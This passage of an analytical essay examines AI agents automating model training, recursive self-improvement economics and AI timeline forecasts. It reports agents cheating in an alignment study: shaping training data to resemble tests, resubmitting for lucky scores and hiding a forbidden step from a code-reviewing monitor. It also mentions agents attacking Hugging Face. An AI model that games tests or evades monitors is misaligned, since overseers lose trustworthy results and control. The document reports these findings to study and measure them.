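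Developers can therefore use domain-specific training to make a model better at training other models, and an automated system can build the tasks. But the Qwen model learned by imitating stronger models, and after training it still scored below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 36.4. The result doesn't show that a leading company could use the same method to make its best model outperform the examples it learns from.

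The filters also limit how much RSI-Craft can help with capability gaps. Gao and colleagues dropped any task on which both a small base model and GPT-5-mini scored below 20%, because such tasks give little useful signal for training. They also dropped tasks that an AI judge graded inconsistently. These choices are sensible for building a reliable collection, but they remove many of the tasks that models find hardest and those on which quality is hardest to judge.

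### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most careful checks on whether an improvement is real come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research fellowship. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. These failures are unwanted behaviours such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

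Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, write it up as a short paper and train the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. They could not copy behaviour from themselves or any stronger model, so the improvement had to come from the training method and the data they were allowed to use.

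The agents tried to improve three to five tests of the same failure at once. For each test, the study measured the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training had closed:

*c* = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for *n* tests is the *n*th root of their product. A method that closes 60% of the distance on two tests and nothing on a third has an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the tests. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

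For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. But when agents had only one test of a failure to work with, the improvement didn't carry over. PostTrainBench agents always had a single test, so their gains may not fully carry over to other tests.

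Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours each and proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents could try again, and their figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. A fairer reading is that trial and error by agents can beat an experienced person's first attempt. The agents are also cheap to run. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour per agent, running five for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding computing power for training, while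 a human researcher earned $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of choosing the tests and checking that they were reliable.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts, a lower rate than in PostTrainBench, and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to resemble the test or hid a forbidden step from the AI monitor that reviewed their code. The monitor had to approve each program before it could run, which may have prevented other violations. The two studies set different tasks and counted cheating differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

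Alignment failures may be easier to fix than most capability gaps, which require a model to learn something new, such as how to do bookkeeping. A model that agrees with a user's mistake can often produce the right answer already, so training only has to make it give that answer.

### Can a model build training for a field it doesn't know?

An AI system has to recognise good work to build good training. If it is weak in the field, it may set unrealistic tasks and reward wrong answers, which would reinforce its mistakes. Foody reports this problem at Mercor when leading models write rubrics for tasks they are weak at.

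PostTrainBench doesn't answer the objection, since its agents were much more capable than the models they trained. One agent, Opus 4.6, can already solve grade-school mathematics problems and write commands to other programs, so it can recognise a bad training example or write a good one. A company that wants to fill a gap in its best model has no stronger model to write or check the training examples.

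But an AI system may not need to know a field if people have already recorded the knowledge it needs. When RSI-Craft rebuilds a medical test, the agent doesn't have to know the answers, because they come with the data. Many firms have similar material. An accounting firm might have several years of invoices, together with the ledgers its auditors approved. An agent could hide the ledgers from a model, have it recreate them from the invoices, and compare the results with the approved versions, even if the agent would make mistakes doing the accounts itself. Research papers can also supply knowledge about training methods, as TrainExplorer's library did.

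This reply is strong for work that leaves a record of the right answer. It is weaker for negotiation, where the file shows the agreed price but not the price a better negotiator would have got. Even in accounting, old ledgers may contain errors or depend on something a client said over the phone. An expert might notice that the record is incomplete, but an agent could miss this and train the model to guess.

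Existing material is also spread unevenly across fields. General question answering makes up 31.7% of RSI-Craft's final collection and safety another 14.6%, while finance is one of the smallest categories. This automation will therefore go furthest in fields where people have already made many datasets. In other fields, agents would need access to companies' private records or to experts who could answer their questions. Experts who only settled doubtful cases could still spend far less time than the specialists who now write environments from scratch.

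### From finding weaknesses to real work

No single test covers the whole process:

| Step | PostTrainBench | RSI-Craft | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | People choose it | Not included | People choose it |
| Get or make data | Agent | Agent, from published datasets | Agent |
| Build the grader | People supply the final test | Agent, from published scoring methods | People supply the tests |
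| Run the training | Agent | Not included, but its tasks ask other agents to do this | Agent |
| Check the gain | Test questions that agents may not train on, and an AI judge that looks for cheating | Automatic checks that the tasks work | Unseen test, ability checks and simulated conversations |

There is least evidence about whether AI systems can find a model's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues mention a system called Self-Harness that looks for an agent's weak points, but it then changes the software around the model rather than the model's weights. Gao and colleagues' recordings suggest that diagnosis is a problem even when people have named the weakness. Some agents tried one training method after another without ever reading the answers their model got wrong. Others left a setting unchanged, so the trained model didn't stop writing when it should have, which they would have noticed if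 they had looked at its output.

Most of the trained models were also tiny compared with commercial ones. Chen and colleagues trained the largest. They ran agents for a week on two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and reduced all ten failures at once. In an early trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. The trial is some evidence that the methods can work on a leading model, but it covered only those ten behaviours and doesn't show that the agent could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

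Mistakes also cost more when agents train larger models. An agent that wastes six hours of one H100 loses less than $20, so it can afford to learn by trial and error. The same mistake on thousands of processors would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Agents could run most of their experiments on small models and try only the best methods on large ones. Chen and colleagues applied their agents' leading methods to larger models in this way, and the methods still worked. Nobody has shown that this works for teaching a model a new professional skill.

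None of these studies tested whether the trained models did better at a job. For example, PostTrainBench used GPT-5-mini to grade the medical conversations, and no doctor or patient judged whether the advice had become more useful. An agent can raise such a score by teaching a model to mention everything on the grader's list of criteria, even if the advice doesn't improve.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents based on Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and open-ended research is harder than raising a known score. Still, an agent that fills a capability gap in a field without an existing test faces a similar problem, because it has to decide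 for itself what counts as success.

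## How fast AI-run gap-filling could go

AI agents can already do much of the routine work of training a model, so the speed of automated gap-filling depends partly on how soon they can do the rest. It also depends on whether better AI speeds up the next improvement, and on how long each field must wait for events that more computing can't speed up, such as a court's verdict. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their models do. Most estimates of the other factors come from economic models.

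### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated or led on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

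A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how much AI contributed, so the ratings depend on an AI system's judgment. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change in ability, because a modest improvement could have moved many tasks that were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads" across it.

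The share of work that AI leads is not a measure of speed. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to find the slowest part of a process. If the tasks Claude leads took up 26% of working time and Claude did them instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made the other 74% one and a half times as fast, research would be about twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude produces so much code that the time people need to review it has become the constraint.

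In its August Risk Report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but it was comparing the company with its own past, when it also had fewer chips, so the two estimates are compatible. Earlier in the year, Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump to Claude Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

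OpenAI's figures show a similar change in daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had worked fewer total hours than its people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came, which is a smaller observation but easier to interpret. Those researchers presumably no longer wait a day for a colleague's help.

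OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic likewise finds that Claude's remaining weakness is choosing goals, which is the work of the company's most senior staff. Filling a gap involves such choices, since someone has to decide whether credit notes or duplicate invoices matter more and when the bookkeeping model is good enough. Agents could make the training much cheaper to build long before they could run the whole process.

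OpenAI reports that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. Naam reads the company's data to October as showing that the length of the tasks its models complete reliably has grown slowly. These findings are compatible, because a model can succeed more often at half-day tasks without becoming able to do two-week ones. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

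### When the feedback loop sustains itself

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, studies what would happen if AI could match the best human researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he says that the people behind the biggest innovations in AI today may number only in the "double digits". If an AI could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Their discoveries would improve the next generation of AI researchers, which would make further discoveries. But research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

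Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which of these effects is stronger. The answer depends on a parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

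2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 3 months, the next two take about 4 and 5.4 months, so progress slows down. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 3 months. If *r* is 1.4, the next two take about 2.5 and 2 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the formula stops it. Eth and Davidson conclude from the historical evidence that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research.

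Automation can speed up research even if *r* is below 1, as long as companies keep adding chips. Before automation, the supply of researchers grows only as fast as companies can hire. Afterwards it grows with both chips and software. If people and chips had been growing equally fast, and *α* is the weight of researchers' labour in research (the remainder being experiments), the long-run rate of software progress rises by a factor of

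1 / (1 − *αr*)

With *α* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8, software would improve about 1.7 times as fast. Many gaps could then be filled a year or more sooner, without anything like an explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether today's loop sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition has three parts:

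(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research, which plays the same role as *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. To satisfy the condition, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

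They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to about a fourfold gain, whereas the condition would require about a ninefold gain over the same period.

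Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably add more than the early ones did. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. One more point today could add much more than the average, but no company has published a figure for this.

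The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, as the surge in agents suggests, the threshold would be higher. These calculations are useful for deciding what companies should measure, but they are too uncertain to show confidently whether companies have crossed the threshold.

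After crossing the line, progress might accelerate sharply for a while, then stall until AI also learned to improve the harder parts of research. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive steps, and AI learns to improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut it by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts of research that are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures.

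### Four or five years of progress in one

Greenblatt expects much faster progress. He told Patel that his median estimate is four or five years' worth of AI progress in the first year after AI research is fully automated. He compares five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5.

Companies couldn't add five years' worth of chips in that year, so more of the progress would have to come from better algorithms. Greenblatt estimates that Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. He thinks that with today's methods, GPT-3's computing power would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, about as good as the best model of three years ago. Better algorithms and data alone have therefore delivered about three and a half years of progress in six and a half years. At that ratio, five years of overall progress would require about nine years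 of algorithmic progress. Greenblatt's figure is roughly eight. AI researchers would have to make that much algorithmic progress in one year, while the easy ideas ran out.

He gives several reasons why AI could become so good at this kind of research. Someone trying to halve a model's training time can measure partial progress, while someone working on a proof may not be able to tell how close they are to finishing. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up rather than interfere with one another. And companies can train AI on small versions of the real work, such as improving a GPT-2-sized model on eight processors or finding a bug planted in a training program. They can also turn an AI researcher's successful experiments into more practice tasks.

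Greenblatt is least confident about decisions on very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. Patel suspects this matters a lot. He points out that many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the method that worked arrived only after companies had far more computing power. Greenblatt replies that those researchers would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs. He agrees that plentiful computing power helps, partly because it makes up for badly chosen settings. They disagree about how far better research can replace experiments.

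Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that it may not replace them very far. The essay notes that experimental computing power and software efficiency have both grown three to four times a year, as one would expect if progress required experiments. It also compares AI research with American manufacturing, where economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. When this number is below 1, more of one input can't fully compensate for a shortage of the other. If *L* is research labour, *E* is experiments and both have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.7 gives

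research output = (½*L*^(−0.43) + ½*E*^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

With *L* and *E* both starting at 1, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 4.5, and no amount of labour can multiply it by much more than 5. That would still be a large acceleration, but companies would need more chips for output to keep growing.

Nobody knows whether the figure from manufacturing applies. Epoch calls its evidence low-quality, and Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure the same quantity in AI companies was inconclusive. AI researchers might also find ways to learn more from each experiment or to do more of their work on small models, which Greenblatt says companies already do to some extent.

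Some algorithms may pay off only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips, so a year of brilliant research on fixed hardware would soon hit a ceiling. Greenblatt's claim about GPT-3's computing power suggests that the real limit is much looser, though it is an informal estimate. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs simply because companies kept making runs larger. If chips became scarce, they would look for methods that suit small ones.

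A more sceptical argument from online discussions of these models is that full automation might not speed up research at all. Today's AI models acquire deep new skills only when someone trains a new version. Even if a model reasoned 200 times as fast as a person, it might be months before a successor had absorbed its discoveries. This delay could slow research in which each new idea builds on the last. It is less of a problem for routine gap-filling, where a short round of extra training may be enough, as when agents in PostTrainBench trained small models within ten hours.

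### Waiting on the world

A simple formula shows what faster research can do for a single gap. If *W* is the time spent waiting on the world, *C* is the time taken by work that AI can speed up, and *a* is the speed-up, the gap takes

*T* = *W* + *C*/*a*

to close. Suppose that *W* is 1 year and *C* is 2 years. Without any speed-up, closing the gap takes 3 years. If AI does its part four times as fast, it takes 1.5 years, and no speed-up, however large, can bring it below 1. The table applies the formula to four fields. All the inputs are invented for illustration, and the times are in years.

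| Field | *W* | *C* | No speed-up | *a* = 4 | *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Bookkeeping | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Selling to businesses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Developing medicines | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Mathematics has a small *W* because a computer can check a proof at once. A bookkeeping model may have to wait for a firm to share its records and for a real accounting period to end. A business can take many months to approve a large purchase, and trials of a medicine must last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Litigation, politics, running a company and most laboratory science also have a large *W*. Epoch reviewed the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials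 safely.

Faster AI research makes closing times more unequal across domains. Without a speed-up, the gap in medicine takes about five times as long to close as the gap in theorem-proving. When AI works 20 times as fast, both gaps close sooner, but the one in medicine takes about 27 times as long as the one in theorem-proving. The unevenness that people notice in AI could therefore grow while gaps are closing fastest.

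*W* can shrink. A more sample-efficient model needs fewer real sales before it sells well, and a company with a hundred willing customers can try a hundred approaches in parallel. A good simulation replaces waiting with computer work, which moves time from *W* to *C*. Cotra and Narayanan's disagreement about games and simulations was largely about how much time developers can move this way. The formula assumes that the work can't happen during the waiting. If the two overlap completely, *T* is the longer of *W* and *C*/*a*, so the first example would take 1 year instead of 1.5.

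Safety measures can add delays. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training and restored it with tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August it imposed further limits on work with Astra-class models. The number of processors assigned to that work fell by another 59.2% in the following week, but research on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A similar pause would delay work on gaps that only the newest model could help fill, while work on easier ones would continue.

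### Which gaps would close first

Companies also choose which gaps to work on. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (Paleka, 2025) argues that every company serious about the race is focused on automating AI research and values other skills mainly as a way to earn or raise money. Companies are already pushing as hard as they can on research, so Paleka expects steady progress there, with few easy gains left. Teaching and fiction writing get much less attention. Once AI research is automated, companies could turn to those fields and fill the gaps quickly, so the change would feel more sudden to a teacher than to a researcher.

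Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential in work unrelated to AI research, because the best people are busy elsewhere. He doesn't expect transfer to prevent this. He writes that training on broad internet data improved models at everything between 2019 and 2023, without anyone intending it. The remaining skills are more specialised and less related to one another, so a similarly broad improvement is less likely.

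Epoch's essay argues for the opposite order, in which a large share of ordinary work would be automated before research, because a researcher's job demands much more than reasoning. It also involves using ordinary software, working with other people and keeping a complex project on track for months, and an AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs. Companies would have a good reason to sell AI for ordinary work as soon as they could, since the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research and development labour.

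Epoch's argument is stronger for medicine or chemistry than for AI research, which needs no laboratory bench and has results that a computer can often measure. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it while models still fell short at many office tasks. But people still choose goals and manage long projects in AI research, and that work is close to what a manager does in any office. If automating the last part of AI research requires those skills, many other gaps may have closed by the time it happens.

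Paleka overestimates how much companies have neglected other work. Office tasks have become one of the main areas of growth in RL environments, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly before anyone had automated AI research. His account better fits work that earns AI companies little, such as keeping the records of a small archive. The gap there may last until AI systems can fill it at almost no cost, and then close within weeks if *W* is small.

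Greenblatt's expectations fall between the two. He thinks AI could replace Patel's video editors at around the time it fully automates AI research, depending on how hard companies work on video. Outmanoeuvring an experienced politician would come later. Once AI research is fully automated, he expects AI to beat people at every job, including those it has to learn from scratch, probably within a year.

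Cunningham and colleagues think a less even outcome is plausible. Their model separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value, and the feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while the bookkeeping model hardly changed. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them, and a lack of data on ordinary work could prevent that. The gap might still close suddenly if a narrow AI researcher, optimizing only for benchmark scores, found a way for models to learn from little data while in use.

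Greenblatt thinks that AI skilled in research and engineering could transform the world even if other capability gaps remained. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to behave in Parliament. AI could design and run factories that make more chips, and it could develop models for further fields from whatever data existed. Greenblatt considers this dangerous because AI systems might build much of the future economy through research that people could not follow.

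## Published forecasts and their uncertainty

Forecasters rarely predict when AI will close a particular gap, such as the one in bookkeeping. Most give dates for much larger milestones, usually the full automation of AI research or an AI that does every kind of mental work better than people. What these dates imply for bookkeeping depends on how the forecaster defines the milestone and how they expect AI to progress from automating research to doing other work.

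### Forecasts from before November 2026

In his August interview with Patel, Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that beats all humans on the job was about 2033, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. He expected progress to start with domain-specific training on small AI research tasks, and the resulting skill to transfer well, though not amazingly well, to a researcher's full job. Automated researchers would then develop the fast-learning AI that other jobs require.

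Greenblatt had defined his terms more exactly in the spring, in his essay for Redwood Research. Full automation means that a company could fire all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. He put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%, almost twice his earlier figure. Parity is a weaker milestone, reached when a company would lose less by firing its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity in AI research was early 2031, and Cotra's for a similar milestone was early 2030. For parity in the industries that supply AI, including mining, construction and manufacturing, Cotra's median was mid-2032 and Greenblatt's was late 2034, but his version also covered winning wars.

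The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, begins its forecast with programming. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

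The group treats TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as a later milestone on the same path. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the median forecasts for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, roughly as far as those for programming. This fits a view in which automated research drives later progress. Anyone who doubts that automating research will lead to automating law and management has more reason to accept the programming date than the TED-AI date.

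Larger groups of forecasters have given later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records. The definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in one occupation could delay the date by decades.

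In late July, the forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and the gap in robotics has lasted longer than most. Neither forecast is for when AI will be able to do a typical office job.

### What changed in November

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, led several forecasters to move their dates much earlier. METR estimated, as quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp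 of RSI?* that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and, because of the report, considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Greenblatt's August dates therefore no longer represent his view.

Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, spoke of a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, implying that the project's figure is higher.

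These revisions are not independent. Mother Jones describes the people making them as a small world, and they were reacting to the same report, whose most important evidence Anthropic had redacted. Other people read the published part differently. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that without that jump the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as staff and experiments, could still be. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

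METR measured tasks with clear specifications, which is the main limitation of its finding for capability gaps. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast at such tasks without improving them any faster at selling or managing. METR's finding therefore supports a forecast of superintelligence only if skills transfer strongly or automated researchers can fill the other gaps.

Lee doubts that step. On the day METR published its report, he wrote that many people expect massive disruption in other professions to begin in 2028 or even 2027, but that he doesn't think it will, because of the sim-to-real gap. His forecast is about AI's effects as well as its abilities, so it could turn out right even if models became good at legal work in 2028, because law firms might take years to reorganise around them.

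Patel has moved towards earlier dates but has given few of his own. In December 2025, when he argued against building skills into models one at a time, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". After the August interview, he wrote that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case for several years of progress happening in a single year. In November, *Quickly, There's No Time* listed him among those who had revised their timelines after METR's report.

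| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date | Route to other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, since revised | Automated AI research |
| Lifland, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Automated AI research |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Varies by expert |
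| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Varies by forecaster |
| Greenblatt, in Patel | August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 2031, since revised | Direct training on research tasks |
| Greenblatt, in Patel | August 2026 | AI better than all humans on the job | About 2033, since revised | Automated research, then learning on the job |
| Todd, in thezvi | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | Covers AI research only |
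| Lee | November 2026 | Massive disruption of other professions | Not in 2027 or 2028 | Simulation works badly, so progress is slower |

Some forecasts for AI research alone extend beyond the next two years. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model that predicted 99% automation in about 2032. His model came out nine months before his colleagues' report on Anthropic, so it doesn't reflect their findings.

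### Adding up the gaps

Some forecasters of automated AI research have used a method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a benchmark close to the work in question and estimates the time needed for everything that the benchmark leaves out. In an early version from 2025, the goal was an AI that would make algorithms improve five times as fast as they would without any AI developed after 2024. The steps were:

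1. Choose the most relevant benchmark, in this case RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks.
2. Estimate when models will get nearly full marks on it.
3. List the most important gaps between full marks and the goal. The list had longer tasks, poorer feedback, large code bases, and the need for AI to become much cheaper or faster than people.
4. Estimate how long each gap would take to cross at the 2024 rate of progress, and add up the times.
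5. Adjust for growth in computing power and for any help that AI gives to research along the way.

If *B* is the date on which models master the benchmark, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the crossing times and *a* is the average speed-up, the forecast is

date = *B* + (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *a*

Suppose that models master the benchmark at the start of 2026 and that the four gaps take 12, 9, 6 and 3 months. They add up to 30 months, so the forecast is mid-2028. If AI doubles the rate of progress, the remaining time falls to 15 months and the forecast becomes spring 2027.

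An advantage of the method is that forecasters must say what is missing. As researchers build harder tests, they can measure gaps they once had to guess at. However, the crossing times, which are the most important inputs, have the least evidence behind them. The gaps that remain on the list tend to be the ones nobody can measure, and those probably close more slowly than forecasters would estimate from recent benchmark progress, as they are tempted to do. For example, a programmer may find that a model beats her in every coding contest but can't do her job for a day, and she may be unable to say exactly what it lacks.

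A forecaster can also leave a gap off the list. If the missing item were research taste and took 24 months to develop, the forecast in the example would move from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Critics of the 2025 version suggested that it left out a more basic ability, coming up with new concepts for AI instead of improving existing ones. Supporters replied that cheap, fast experiments would help people find new concepts too, and that published research contains many ideas that nobody has followed up. Both replies are reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of how many months this ability would take to develop.

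Adding the times can also make the forecast too late. Developers can work on long tasks and large code bases simultaneously. If all four gaps in the example closed in parallel, developers would reach the goal when the longest one closed, after 12 months instead of 30. The actual time is probably between the two, since a model that can't handle large code bases will have trouble learning to handle long projects in them.

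The method is hard to extend to every field. A forecaster would need a separate benchmark and list of gaps for bookkeeping, for litigation and for sales. The published versions avoid this by forecasting AI research and assuming that everything else follows fairly soon.

### Why two medians can be further apart than the expected lag

In August, Greenblatt's median forecasts for when AI would automate AI research and when it would beat people at every job were about two years apart. But he also said that once he saw AI fully automating AI research, the second milestone would probably follow within a year. These statements are consistent, because the gap between the median dates for two milestones need not equal the median time between them.

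Suppose that there are three equally likely worlds:

| World | AI research automated | Lag in years | AI better at every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 5 | 2034 |
| B | 2031 | 1 | 2032 |
| C | 2040 | 1 | 2041 |

The median date for automated research is 2031. The completion dates are 2032, 2034 and 2041, so their median is 2034. The medians are 3 years apart, but the median lag is 1 year, because two of the three worlds have a lag of 1 year.

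In this example the long lag follows the earliest automation date, but the result doesn't depend on that. If the lag is independent of the date, with a one in three chance of 5 years and a two in three chance of 1 year, the median is still 2031 for automation and 2034 for completion. The difference disappears only if the long lag always follows the latest automation date. The completion dates are then 2030, 2032 and 2045, and their median is 2032, 1 year after the median automation date.

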